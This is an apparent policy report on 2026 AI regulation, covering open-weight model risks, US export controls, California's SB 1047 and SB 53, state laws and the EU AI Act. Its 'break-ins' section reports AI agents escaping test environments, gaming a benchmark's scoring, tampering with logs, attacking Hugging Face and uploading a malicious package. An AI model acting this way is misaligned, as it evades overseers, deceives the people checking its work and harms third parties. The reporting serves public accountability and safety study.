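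These commitments are voluntary, and Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes Semafor's description of the accord as "nonbinding". The task force has no reported power to stop a release, fine a company or demand a model for testing. If a signatory missed the deadline, officials would have to rely on persuasion or on other agencies' powers, such as the export controls that Commerce used in June.

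Outside auditors could still be useful because, working inside a company, they might see things that a 30-day review of a nearly finished model would miss, such as how the company trains its models and whether staff follow its safety policies. But each company will choose its own auditor, and it may hire one a month before it has the internal standards an auditor would normally check its work against. The commitments don't include a deadline for finishing the audits.

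## Open-weight models and the break-ins during testing

In June 2026, US officials restricted models from Anthropic and OpenAI without publicly citing any damage the models had done. That same year, Chinese developers published models that came close to the frontier, and models from four American companies broke into other organisations' systems during tests. No US authority publicly restricted a model in response to either development.

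### How close open-weight models have come

Kimi K3.1 Pro, which Moonshot launched on October 23, has nearly caught up with frontier models in some kinds of work. It scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 58.2% and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 66.4%. Moonshot has since put the weights on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models, where anyone can download them.

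The model is also good at hacking. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that it solved 81% of the tasks in Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws, up from 33.3% for Kimi K3. Moonshot had removed cyberattack material from the model's training, and a version trained without those cuts solved 90.5%.

Moonshot said it did not want to publish weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). Moonshot said an open-weight model from its Chinese rival DeepSeek had scored 85.7%. The new Kimi model did not beat that score, though it would have if Moonshot had not filtered its training data. Beijing had proposed export controls on AI hacking tools a week before the launch. Moonshot must have begun filtering before the proposal,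 though it may have anticipated the controls.

Filtering training data probably lasts longer as a safeguard than training a model to refuse. Someone who downloads the weights can easily remove the refusals, but would have to teach the model any material it never learned. Still, a drop from 90.5% to 81% is modest, perhaps because hacking relies heavily on general coding skill, which Moonshot kept.

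Broader tests have shown a wider gap. In April 2026 CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in five fields, including cyberattacks, software engineering and mathematics, and put it about eight months behind the best American models. The tests DeepSeek chose suggested a gap of about two months. CAISI's figure is more convincing because CAISI fixed its list of tests in advance and included some that were not public. On its overall scale, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 points and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800. That lead means GPT-5.5 would succeed more than nine times in ten on a task that DeepSeek V4 Pro had an even chance of solving.

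On cyber tasks alone, UK AISI's estimate was four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025. The institute also found that a full-length run of the simulated company-network attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. The DeepSeek model didn't get as far, but an attacker could run it about 70 times for the price of one Opus run.

### What governments did with the test results

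CAISI's early reports on Chinese models were reassuring. In the first, from September 2025, CAISI found that DeepSeek's models lagged behind American ones in performance, cost, security and adoption. That December, it reported that Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking was the most capable Chinese model when it was released but had few users. A month after release, the model had less than 5% as many downloads as OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss had at the same point. CAISI also tested Kimi K2 Thinking for censorship. The model's answers agreed with about 26% of the Communist Party talking points in the test when the questions were in Chinese, compared with 7% when they were in English.

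Much of this reassurance was gone within a year. By May 2026, DeepSeek V4 Pro was cheaper to use than the closest American equivalent on five of seven benchmarks. In July, the joint test of Kimi K3 showed that its safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. By October, the three most used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, were all Chinese, according to ChinaTechNews' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026).

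Governments did keep Chinese AI off their own equipment, but some of the best-known bans came before any of these evaluations. Texas and Australia barred DeepSeek from official devices in early 2025, and Reuters reported in March 2025 that parts of the Commerce Department had done the same. Officials were mostly worried about data reaching China, a risk they could see without a capability evaluation. The US government has also been inconsistent. In September 2026, Reuters reported that a US government website was using a model from the Chinese company Alibaba to let people search proposed federal regulations. The FBI had accused the model's developer of copying Anthropic's technology.

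A device ban protects the people who would otherwise use the model. For example, the security firm CrowdStrike found that DeepSeek-R1 was up to 50% more likely to write code with severe security flaws when a prompt touched on subjects the Communist Party considers sensitive, according to a commentary in Just Security. That is a good reason to keep the model off government laptops. But a ban doesn't stop a criminal from using the model to attack those laptops, which is closer to the danger officials cited for restricting Fable 5.

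### Why the usual tools stop working

Anthropic could switch off Fable 5 because every request went through computers it controlled, but Moonshot cannot switch off a copy of Kimi K3 that someone else is running. Barnett puts the weights of the top open models at about one terabyte, small enough for a portable hard drive. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 chips or more, but a cluster of a few chips can run it.

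In theory, a government can still act before a model's weights are released. The American and British testers published their findings on Kimi K3 four days before Moonshot's deadline for releasing the weights. But Moonshot is based in Beijing, so only the Chinese government could have ordered it to wait.

The August framework also leaves out American open-weight models, such as Nvidia's Nemotron and Meta's Muse Glimmer, even though their developers are within US jurisdiction and officials could ask them to wait before publishing. According to Axios, the framework states that nothing in it should be read as restricting open models after release. Officials may have seen little danger in these American models, which were less capable than the best closed ones. They had also heard strong objections from industry.

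### The argument over open weights

高 (2026) reported in the Chinese business outlet Yicai (*白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？*) that Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia opposed early limits on the models themselves. The companies argued that open models increase competition and strengthen cyber defence, and that without them a few closed developers would monopolise the market. They also had commercial reasons. Nvidia, for example, can sell chips to anyone who wants to run a model.

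Some evidence supports the claim about defence. When OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face in July, Hugging Face used open-weight models to help fend them off, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. A defender running its own copy of a model needn't worry that a developer's classifier will block its questions, or that the model will disappear overnight as Fable 5 did. Attackers get the same benefits, and one incident isn't enough to tell which side gains more.

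David Sacks accused the leading closed developers of wanting the government to "eliminate their open-source competition". A source in Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) said those developers or their allies brought officials an idea for banning open-source models every three to five months. OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman told Axios he had not been involved in any talks with the administration about banning Chinese open models, but he spoke only for himself, so his statement doesn't contradict the source's.

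Some officials wanted to act against Chinese models well before Kimi K3. In 2025 they considered at least four measures, but colleagues who feared that regulation would stifle innovation stopped all of them. Those colleagues included Sriram Krishnan, then a White House adviser. The table shows these attempts alongside what came later.

| Measure | Intended effect | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Entity List, Commerce's list of companies that need special export licences | Cut American companies off from Chinese laboratories | Dropped in 2025, threatened again in July 2026, not imposed by mid-November |
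| Security advisory from the NSA and the National Cyber Director | Discourage American companies from using Chinese models | Dropped |
| Executive order on hosting | Make companies that host Chinese models guarantee their security and accept liability for breaches | Dropped |
| Supply-chain rules | Use Commerce's powers over domestic supply chains against Chinese open-weight models | Drafted in summer 2025, then dropped |
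| Public disclosure | Make companies state on their websites that they use Chinese models | Under discussion in November 2026 |
| Rule on chips in foreign data centres | Stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips remotely | Issued in November 2026 |

The first five measures target the use of Chinese models in America, so they would do little to stop attackers abroad. The Entity List's effect within America is also uncertain, because the list mainly governs what companies may send to a listed firm, and someone who downloads a free file sends the firm almost nothing. Companies might still stop using the models to avoid legal trouble.

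Three people told Reuters that officials liked the disclosure plan because it would discourage the use of Chinese models without new restrictions that might anger industry or Beijing. Those reasons don't show that the models are safe. Airbnb, one of the companies the plan would cover, said it used only a limited number of Chinese models and ran them through American providers.

### Distillation and chips

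In July, Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, accused Moonshot of using large-scale distillation to build Kimi K3, and the administration said the company had copied Anthropic's Fable. But Kratsios defended "legitimate AI distillation", which developers commonly use to make smaller and cheaper models. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that sanctions and Entity List designations "will be on the table" for companies whose distillation amounted to theft, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026). Brockman thought it was too early to tell whether recent Chinese models had copied OpenAI's.

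Lawfare's *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* said the administration "seems certain" to put some Chinese companies on the Entity List. But Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action*, found that the administration had listed none over distillation by mid-October. Meanwhile, Anthropic defended itself by changing its service, for example by preventing users from editing a conversation's history to extract the model's reasoning.

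In the same week that officials denounced Moonshot, their own testers reported that Kimi K3 was well behind the best American models at cyberattacks. The gap may have been smaller in practice, because the testers had switched off the American models' safeguards, while Kimi K3's were too weak to matter. Even so, the officials complained mostly about stolen technology and lost business. Neither has any bearing on how dangerous the model is, which suggests that the officials were driven more by rivalry with China than by the test results.

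The administration also targeted Moonshot's chip supply. The Commerce Department's export-control agency, BIS, opened a formal investigation into whether Chinese companies were getting advanced American chips, as Schwartz reported in *U.S. Investigates Chinese AI Companies' Access to Chips Amid Moonshot Accusations*. On November 16 Commerce issued a rule on chip sales to data centres abroad, which Chinese developers had used to get around the controls. The rule restricts sales to third-party data centres in countries under arms embargoes and requires licences for five more countries, according to Johnson's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026). The Select Committee on the CCP welcomed the rule as protecting "America's lead in the AI race" in *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026).

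The stated reason for chip controls was rivalry, but they also make some sense as a safety measure. In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Khawam (2026) argues that export controls can still work if governments apply them at the right points. Training is one such point because it needs far more chips than running the finished model. Unnamed sources told The Business Times that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses access to these data centres entirely. That delay would give defenders more time to prepare for its next model but would not affect copies of Kimi K3.1 Pro that people already have.

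### The break-ins

In August, Kimi K3 got out of a test environment to look up a benchmark's answers online. By then, American developers had reported more serious incidents. OpenAI disclosed in July that some of its most capable models had broken into Hugging Face's production systems during a cybersecurity test. The company had reduced the models' safeguards for the test and believed it had isolated them from the outside world.

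OpenAI let three outside researchers, two from METR and one from the AI safety group Redwood Research, investigate on its premises for six days. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), states that OpenAI redacted nothing important to their conclusions except where noted. They found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately had communicated on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

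Within four hours, the agents had found a way to cheat on the test, according to a summary by Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators. They then worked together for days to make the scoring system accept the cheating, and tried to tamper with logs. The investigators thought the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how OpenAI was scoring the test, rather than to steal the answers.

Anthropic disclosed four break-ins between July 30 and September 9. It had told its models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. In one case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic judged that its models had behaved recklessly and had discounted evidence that the systems were real. It found no attempt by the models to hide their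 actions. Meta confirmed to CNN that one of its models had entered another company's systems during testing, and The Indian Express reported that Google's Gemini had hacked three companies.

Woodward and Rogoyski object to describing OpenAI's models as having gone rogue. They argue that the models did what OpenAI had told them to do, and they blame the people who removed the safeguards and did not isolate the test properly. Their argument about responsibility is persuasive, since a company that tests hacking tools should expect them to hack. It is less convincing as an explanation of the models' behaviour, because nobody had told the agents to set up a message board or tamper with logs. Better isolation would have kept that behaviour inside the test environment but would not have stopped it.

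### The American response

The break-ins did not lead to any public order or request from Washington to withdraw or limit a model. The Pentagon's ban on Mythos came from its earlier dispute with Anthropic, and the August review framework reportedly covers models that a company is about to release. The voluntary accord of September 29 was more relevant because it included a provision on keeping models out of systems they should not enter.

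METR wanted independent investigators to find the root causes of such incidents. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* (2026) describes questions they would ask, including whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour and whether the company's fixes would address the cause. A full investigation could take weeks or months. No federal agency has publicly ordered one, although the European Commission has made its own inquiries.

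The strongest official action in the United States came from a state, California, which sued OpenAI on November 16, alleging that the attack on Hugging Face was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the Los Angeles Times reported. The lawsuit doesn't itself restrict any model. It could make careless testing expensive, but a court may take years to decide whether OpenAI was at fault, and by then the company will be testing much stronger models.

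A review before release would probably not have prevented the attack. The administration cleared GPT-5.6 on July 7, and OpenAI later said the incident took place during the week beginning that day. Whether or not GPT-5.6 was involved, officials checking the safeguards on a public product had little reason to inspect the company's internal test network. Woodward and Rogoyski likewise argue that regulation in general concentrates on the terms of release and pays too little attention to how companies use and contain their models.

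Withdrawing the models from customers would not have helped much either. The agents escaped from tests run with reduced safeguards, so the remedy was to improve the test environments or stop the tests. Restrictions on closed models also send some customers elsewhere. Lawfare notes that the Chinese developer Z.ai released GLM-5.2 the day after the June 12 order and promised borderless access. That response may have made officials reluctant to take another American model off the market.

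But officials did have some power over what happened inside companies. An order like the one in June, which shut out Anthropic's foreign employees, could have disrupted OpenAI's testing, though it would have been a clumsy way to fix a test network. Officials could also have asked OpenAI to suspend such tests, as they had asked it to limit GPT-5.6. If they did so privately, nobody has reported it.

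Mythos 5 is the closest comparison. When Commerce lifted its controls on the model, it kept the right to reimpose them. Anthropic then disclosed that Mythos 5 had uploaded malicious software to a real public repository. That was stronger evidence of harm than anything in Amazon's report, yet Commerce did not publicly reimpose the licence requirement. Officials may have trusted Anthropic more because it reported the incident itself, or thought a licence for foreign users was the wrong remedy. They had also seen in June how many people lost access when Anthropic had to comply with the controls.

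## California's vetoed bill and the law that followed

The federal government restricted models in 2026 mostly through private calls and letters. California had publicly debated a similar power two years earlier. In August 2024 its legislature passed SB 1047, which would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29. Exactly a year later he signed a milder law, SB 53, which makes developers disclose how they manage such risks but gives the state no power to stop a release. The bills, the votes and the governor's reasons are all on record, so comparing what people asked for with what they got is easier than in the federal cases.

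### What SB 1047 would have done

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) would have covered models that took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations to train and cost more than $100 million in computing. By public estimates, no model on sale at the time had used that much computing. A company that altered someone else's covered model would have become responsible for the altered version if it used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and spent more than $10 million on them. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, stressed that these cost thresholds would exempt most smaller start-ups, according to West Hawaii Today's *Gavin Newsom vetoes California’s contentious AI safety bill* (2024).

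The bill aimed to prevent "critical harm", which included mass casualties from chemical, biological or nuclear weapons and at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. Before training a covered model, a developer had to write a safety protocol and be able to shut down every copy it controlled. Before release, it had to test whether the model could cause critical harm, add safeguards, and keep records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests. The developer could not release the model if an unreasonable risk remained. From 2026, it also had to have an outside auditor check compliance every year.

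No state office would have approved models in advance. A developer could file its statement of compliance up to 30 days after release. The attorney general could sue over a violation and seek a court order to stop it. If the violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could reach 10% of the cost of the computing used in training, or 30% for a repeat violation. For a model that cost $1 billion to train, the maximum penalties would be $100 million and $300 million.

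The vetoed bill's court process would have been much slower than the export controls that shut down Fable 5 within hours, and it would have given developers more protection. The attorney general would have had to persuade a judge that the risk was unreasonable, while Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick did not have to explain his order to anyone.

The bill also contained a rough test of marginal uplift. It excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably get from sources other than covered models. Anthropic's main defence in June 2026 was that rival models could find the same flaws as Fable 5. Under SB 1047, a comparison with another covered model, meaning a large and expensive one, would not have counted, though a comparison with a small model might have. This would have stopped developers from justifying a new covered model on the grounds that an earlier one could do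 the same harm.

### Who lobbied, and for what

Wiener had already softened the bill by the time it passed. The February version would have required developers to determine whether they could reasonably believe that a model had no hazardous capability and was not close to having one, as Foley & Lardner's *California proposes the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems* explains. The final version required them to take reasonable care.

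Anthropic prompted some of the later changes. In July it asked the legislature to remove most of the state's power to act before a model had done harm, and Wiener accepted part of what it wanted. The company then told Newsom that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though it still found some parts "concerning or ambiguous".

OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill. OpenAI argued that the federal government should handle national security risks and that the bill would drive engineers and companies out of California. Meta, which published its models' weights, objected to being held responsible for what other people did with altered copies. The investors Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator warned that the bill would harm start-ups. Few start-ups could spend $100 million on one training run, but many build products on open-weight models and would have been worse off if companies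 like Meta had stopped publishing them.

Eight California Democrats in Congress urged Newsom to veto the bill, and Nancy Pelosi, the former House speaker, separately opposed it. Newsom's own party controlled the legislature that had passed the bill, so opposition from fellow Democrats allowed him to veto it without seeming to side with Republicans.

Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited scientists in the field, supported the bill, while Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, and Fei-Fei Li of Stanford opposed it. More than 100 current and former employees of leading AI companies signed a letter in favour, and so did film actors including Jane Fonda and Mark Hamill. The actors' union SAG-AFTRA also supported the bill, as did Elon Musk, who in 2026 lobbied against a voluntary federal scheme.

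Both sides quoted polls. The Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute, a think tank that favours regulation, polled Californians three times that summer and found support rising from 59% to 70%. Its last poll, in late August, described a law that would require safety tests for advanced AI and make developers liable for catastrophic harm if they failed to take appropriate precautions. In that poll, 13% were opposed, and the margin of error was about four points.

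A poll by the California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed the bill, found 28% in favour and 46% against. In its question, the Chamber described a new state agency that would decide how companies could develop AI. It also said that small start-ups might have to pay tens of millions of dollars if they failed to carry out bureaucrats' orders, and that companies might leave, taking jobs with them.

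Most respondents had probably never read about SB 1047, so they were judging the pollsters' descriptions of it. The institute's wording left out the costs. The Chamber's wording was less accurate. The bill created a board but did not let it decide how anyone built a model, and it applied to very few start-ups. Californians apparently liked safety tests and disliked bureaucracy, but Newsom could not learn from either poll how they would weigh one against the other.

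### The veto and the argument about size

The legislature had passed the bill by 48 votes to 16 in the Assembly and 30 to 9 in the Senate, according to the encyclopedia article *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. Overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in each house, or 54 votes in the Assembly and 27 in the Senate. The Assembly's vote was six short of that, so whether the bill became law depended on Newsom.

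Newsom (2024) objected mainly that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models. He wrote in *SB 1047 Veto Message* that this could give the public "a false sense of security", because "smaller, specialized models may emerge as equally or even more dangerous". He also criticized the bill for ignoring whether a system was used in high-risk settings, made critical decisions or handled sensitive data. But he agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting.

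The possible danger of small models is a strange reason for a veto, since the obvious remedy is to cover more models. The bill's opponents in industry wanted the state to cover fewer or none. Events since 2024 partly support the claim that small models can be dangerous. In June 2026 Anthropic's small model Claude Haiku 4.5 could produce the same exploit demonstration that had alarmed officials about Fable 5. OpenAI described its cheaper GPT-5.6 Terra as roughly equal to GPT-5.5, its best model a few months earlier. A fixed amount of computing produces a more capable model each year, so any computing threshold written into a law goes out of date. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes a similar criticism, that the bill's threshold could miss smaller models trained by more efficient methods.

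However, the abilities that worried governments most did not appear first in small models. Mythos Preview, the first model to finish UK AISI's simulated attack on a company network, came from one of the companies that spend most on training. Developers rarely publish how much computing power they use, so the link between size and danger is hard to measure. Size seems to be a fair guide to which models will first pose a new danger, but a poor one to which models will pose it a year or two later.

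Supporters of the bill replied that SB 1047 used size to decide who had to run tests and the risk of critical harm to decide what a developer could release. A developer knows roughly how much computing it will use before training starts, but it learns what the model can do only after training, so some rule has to pick out the models worth testing before anyone has the results. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who supported the bill, added that its safeguards mostly required a developer to have a policy, tell the state what it was and follow it.

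The bill would also have let a state agency revise the computing threshold every year, starting by January 2027. But it fixed the minimum training cost at $100 million, adjusted only for inflation, and the agency could not lower it. Newsom was right on this point, because a model that cost $20 million to train would have been exempt however dangerous it was.

Newsom's preference for regulating AI according to where it is used would work for software that approves loans or reads medical scans. It works less well for weapons and hacking, because people can ask for help with those in an ordinary chat window. He criticised the bill for applying strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system. But Amazon's researchers got help from Fable 5 with finding flaws in code, which is one of the most ordinary uses of a model.

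Newsom also opens the veto message by noting that California is home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. Earlier that month, he had told a technology conference that he worried the bill would have a chilling effect, especially on open-source developers. Industry had been making that argument for months, but it gets much less space in the message than the argument about size, so the order of the reasons in the message may not match their importance to him.

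### From the expert report to SB 53

When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he said that a group of academics including Li would help the state develop better rules. Fortune (2024) pointed out that Li had been a vocal opponent of the bill and ran an AI start-up that had raised $230 million. Her selection made a similar bill less likely, though she was only one of the group's three leaders.

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which the group published in June 2025, took no position on any bill. It recommended that developers disclose more about their safety practices, that the state collect incident reports, and that the law protect employees who raise concerns. On size, it treated training compute as a useful first filter that lawmakers should combine with other measures, which was closer to Wiener's view than to the veto message.

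Wiener built his next bill on these recommendations. The table compares it with the bill Newsom had vetoed, using the text of the law in GovBuddy's *SB 53*.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (signed 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Over 10^26 operations and $100 million | Over 10^26 operations; most duties apply only to companies with revenue above $500 million |
| Release of a dangerous model | Banned if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable | Allowed; the developer must publish a report by the time of release |
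| Shutdown | Developer must be able to switch off every copy it controls | No requirement |
| Outside audit | Every year from 2026 | No requirement |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| Highest penalty | 10% of training compute cost, then 30% | $1 million per violation |
| Court order against a violation | Yes | None in the sections on developers' safety duties |

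SB 53 uses the same computing threshold as the bill Newsom had rejected for focusing on large models, and it adds a revenue test that concentrates its duties on large companies. According to the law, smaller companies' models may also become dangerous and need further legislation. If size had been Newsom's real objection to the earlier bill, it is hard to see why he signed SB 53. His change of mind can still be defended, because a badly chosen threshold does less damage in a law that only requires paperwork.

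The new law is also harder to update, although Newsom had called adaptability "critical". The agency in SB 1047 could have changed the computing threshold by regulation. Under SB 53, the Department of Technology can only recommend a new definition of a frontier model each year, and the legislature must pass it. Lawmakers elsewhere have the same difficulty, and the Center for Data Innovation's *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026) warns that an overly broad definition can burden harmless models.

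The strongest part of SB 53 requires large developers to follow their own published safety frameworks, so breaking a promise in one is illegal. This requirement is less demanding than it looks, because Stelling and colleagues found most of those promises vague, and a developer can change its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. A cautious lawyer would probably advise a company to promise less. The penalties also apply only to large developers, so a company with a frontier model and $400 million in revenue has some duties but faces no fine for neglecting them.

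The definition of an incident is also narrow. Developers must report catastrophic harm, meaning more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage, and certain events that hurt or kill someone. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 seems to fit neither description. It would count only if a model had deceived its developer to escape monitoring in a way that showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Arguably it did, since OpenAI's agents tried to tamper with logs. SB 1047 would have covered the attack more easily, because its definition included a model acting without a user's request, if that raised the risk of critical harm.

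SB 53 gives the state some information it would not otherwise have. Large developers must regularly send the Office of Emergency Services summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally, including unreleased ones. The summaries are exempt from public records requests.

Newsom presented the law as a blueprint for other states, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), however, quotes him as saying elsewhere that it "does a little, not enough". The group itself complains that the law has no systematic way to check whether companies comply, so the state must rely on whistleblowers, the press and the attorney general's suspicions.

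### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed its own bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025, before California enacted SB 53. Like SB 1047, that version would have banned the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul agreed to sign it only with changes that removed the ban and brought the bill close to SB 53. The amended law, signed in March 2026, requires developers to publish safety plans, report serious incidents and answer to the state's Department of Financial Services, according to Intelligibberish's *AI Regulation Tracker* (2026). It takes effect on January 1, 2027.

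Illinois followed with SB 315, which the legislature passed in May 2026. It copies most of the other two laws and adds an annual independent audit of large developers. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* notes that advocates had tried and failed to get an audit into both earlier laws. The audits start in 2028, according to Engine's *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026). Center for American Entrepreneurship's *America needs a consistent national approach to AI regulation* (2026) objected that nobody can yet carry out such audits credibly. That objection is fair as of mid-2026, but a legal requirement with a start date is also a good way to create demand for auditors.

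OpenAI, which had fought SB 1047, endorsed the Illinois bill. It called the approach "reverse federalism", in which a few large states agree on rules that become the national standard. By then OpenAI already had to follow California's law and would soon have to follow New York's nearly identical one, so a third added little burden, and matching state laws are easier to follow than different ones. All three laws let developers meet some duties by following equivalent federal standards (Morrison Foerster, *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws*, 2026). There is a separate dispute over whether Congress should override the state laws altogether.

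*Regulating the Frontier* (2026), by John Bailey of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, calls mandatory transparency "the right starting point" because AI changes faster than detailed rules can follow. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report led by Scott Singer, makes the related argument that acting early can lock in bad rules and acting late can leave people exposed, while disclosure produces the evidence for better rules later. Both arguments are sensible as long as somebody uses the evidence. Three states have now passed laws that require safety reports, but none of them specifies what a state should do when a report describes a dangerous model.

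Two people who worked on the Carnegie report have since joined companies that these laws regulate. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who had also helped lead the governor's expert group, went to Anthropic, and Dean Ball, an adviser on the report, went to OpenAI. The moves suggest that states and the industry draw on the same small pool of experts, but they do not show that either man's advice was biased.

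### Enforcement in 2026

The first public accusation under SB 53 came in February 2026, about six weeks after the law took effect. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without following its own safety commitments. OpenAI told Fortune that it was "confident in our compliance". The group argued that even if OpenAI's rules were unclear, the company should have clarified them before the release. Its founder, Tyler Johnston, said a violation would be "especially embarrassing given how low the floor SB 53 sets is", Fortune reported. The dispute was an early example of how hard it is to enforce safety commitments that a company has worded itself.

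The attorney general's office said only that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws, and it has not announced a penalty over the release. Its biggest case so far concerns the attack on Hugging Face. It served OpenAI with a subpoena in September (California Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026) and sued in November. The first page of the complaint cites unfair-competition and public-nuisance law, both far older than SB 53, and asks for an injunction as well as penalties. The state is therefore using older laws to seek the kind of court order that SB 1047 would have provided and SB 53 does not.

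### The price of passing a law

SB 53, the 2025 law, dropped the ban on dangerous releases in SB 1047, the 2024 bill, and the court orders to enforce it. Those provisions would have let the state act against a particular model. SB 53 also dropped the shutdown requirement, the audits and the large penalties. OpenAI, Google, Meta and major investors had opposed SB 1047. Anthropic had given it only qualified support, but endorsed SB 53 before it passed. California appears to have given up the power to restrict models in order to get a law passed.

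Industry pressure is one possible reason, but there are others. Wiener needed Newsom's signature, so after the veto he had good reason to write the bill that the governor's experts had recommended. The state also lacked testers comparable to CAISI or UK AISI, so it might have struggled to prove in court that a model's risk was unreasonable. Newsom had cited federal work on national security risks in his veto message, and in 2024 it was reasonable to expect that work to guide the states. But by late 2026, CAISI had stopped publishing its research.

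The Illinois audit provision helps a little in choosing between these explanations. It passed with OpenAI's support after similar监 provisions had failed in California and New York, which suggests that the consent of large developers matters. But Illinois also voted weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, when the danger was easier to explain to legislators. Fortune reported that the bill's sponsor, Senator Mary Edly-Allen, dismissed a threat from Trump against states that regulate AI, so at least some legislators were willing to take a political risk.

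The ban on dangerous releases is better evidence. Legislatures in California and New York both passed one, and in both states it failed once the bill reached the governor. A governor answers for the whole state's economy and, as one person, is easier to lobby than a legislature. The governors may also have doubted that a state should make such decisions alone. The public record does not show how much each of these factors mattered, but it does show that legislative majorities in two large states were willing to go further than the final laws.

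## Written regimes in the European Union and China

Under the European Union's AI Act, which became law in August 2024, the European Commission can tell a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. California gave up this kind of power. Since 2023 China has required developers to register public AI services before launch, and a national standard sets pass marks for the tests. Developers could read both the European and Chinese rules before they built the models of 2026, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic mostly had to ask the US government what it wanted.

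### Which models the AI Act covers

The Act's strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which roughly means that their unusual capabilities could do harm on a large scale. Under Article 51, which Prighter's *Chapter 5 (Art. 51 — 56)* reproduces, a model qualifies if it has "high impact capabilities", judged by benchmarks and other technical methods. It also qualifies if the Commission decides, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists, that the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent.

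The law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. A common estimate of this number is six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens would need about 9 × 10^24 operations, just under the threshold, and another two trillion tokens would put it over.

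The European threshold is a tenth of California's, so it covers many models that are well behind the frontier. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) explains that a developer can contest the presumption by showing that its model's capabilities pose no systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model that nobody reported to it, according to EY (2025). This power addresses Governor Newsom's main objection to SB 1047, which was that a small but dangerous model could escape the law just because it was cheap to train.

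The system still depends on what developers tell the Commission. In November 2026, several campaign groups and researchers including Stuart Russell urged EU leaders to build the capacity to check companies' claims about computing use and test results. They complained that the most demanding duties depend on providers' own declarations (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

A developer must notify the Commission once it knows it is building a model in the top category. According to Nemko's *EU AI Act enforcement starts with AI lab security requests*, the developer must also test the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and the computers that hold it. These duties are in addition to the documentation and copyright rules for all general-purpose models. None of them requires the Commission's approval before release.

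### From a question to a recall

The EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began on August 2, 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them until August 2, 2026. During that year, its AI Office, which handles these models, held what it calls technical compliance dialogues. The Commission still describes these talks as its "first tool of choice", with formal powers in reserve.

The Commission's first formal power, under Article 91, is to request the documents that the Act requires and any other information it needs to judge whether a company complies. Springlex's *Article 91 Power to request documentation and information* reproduces the article.

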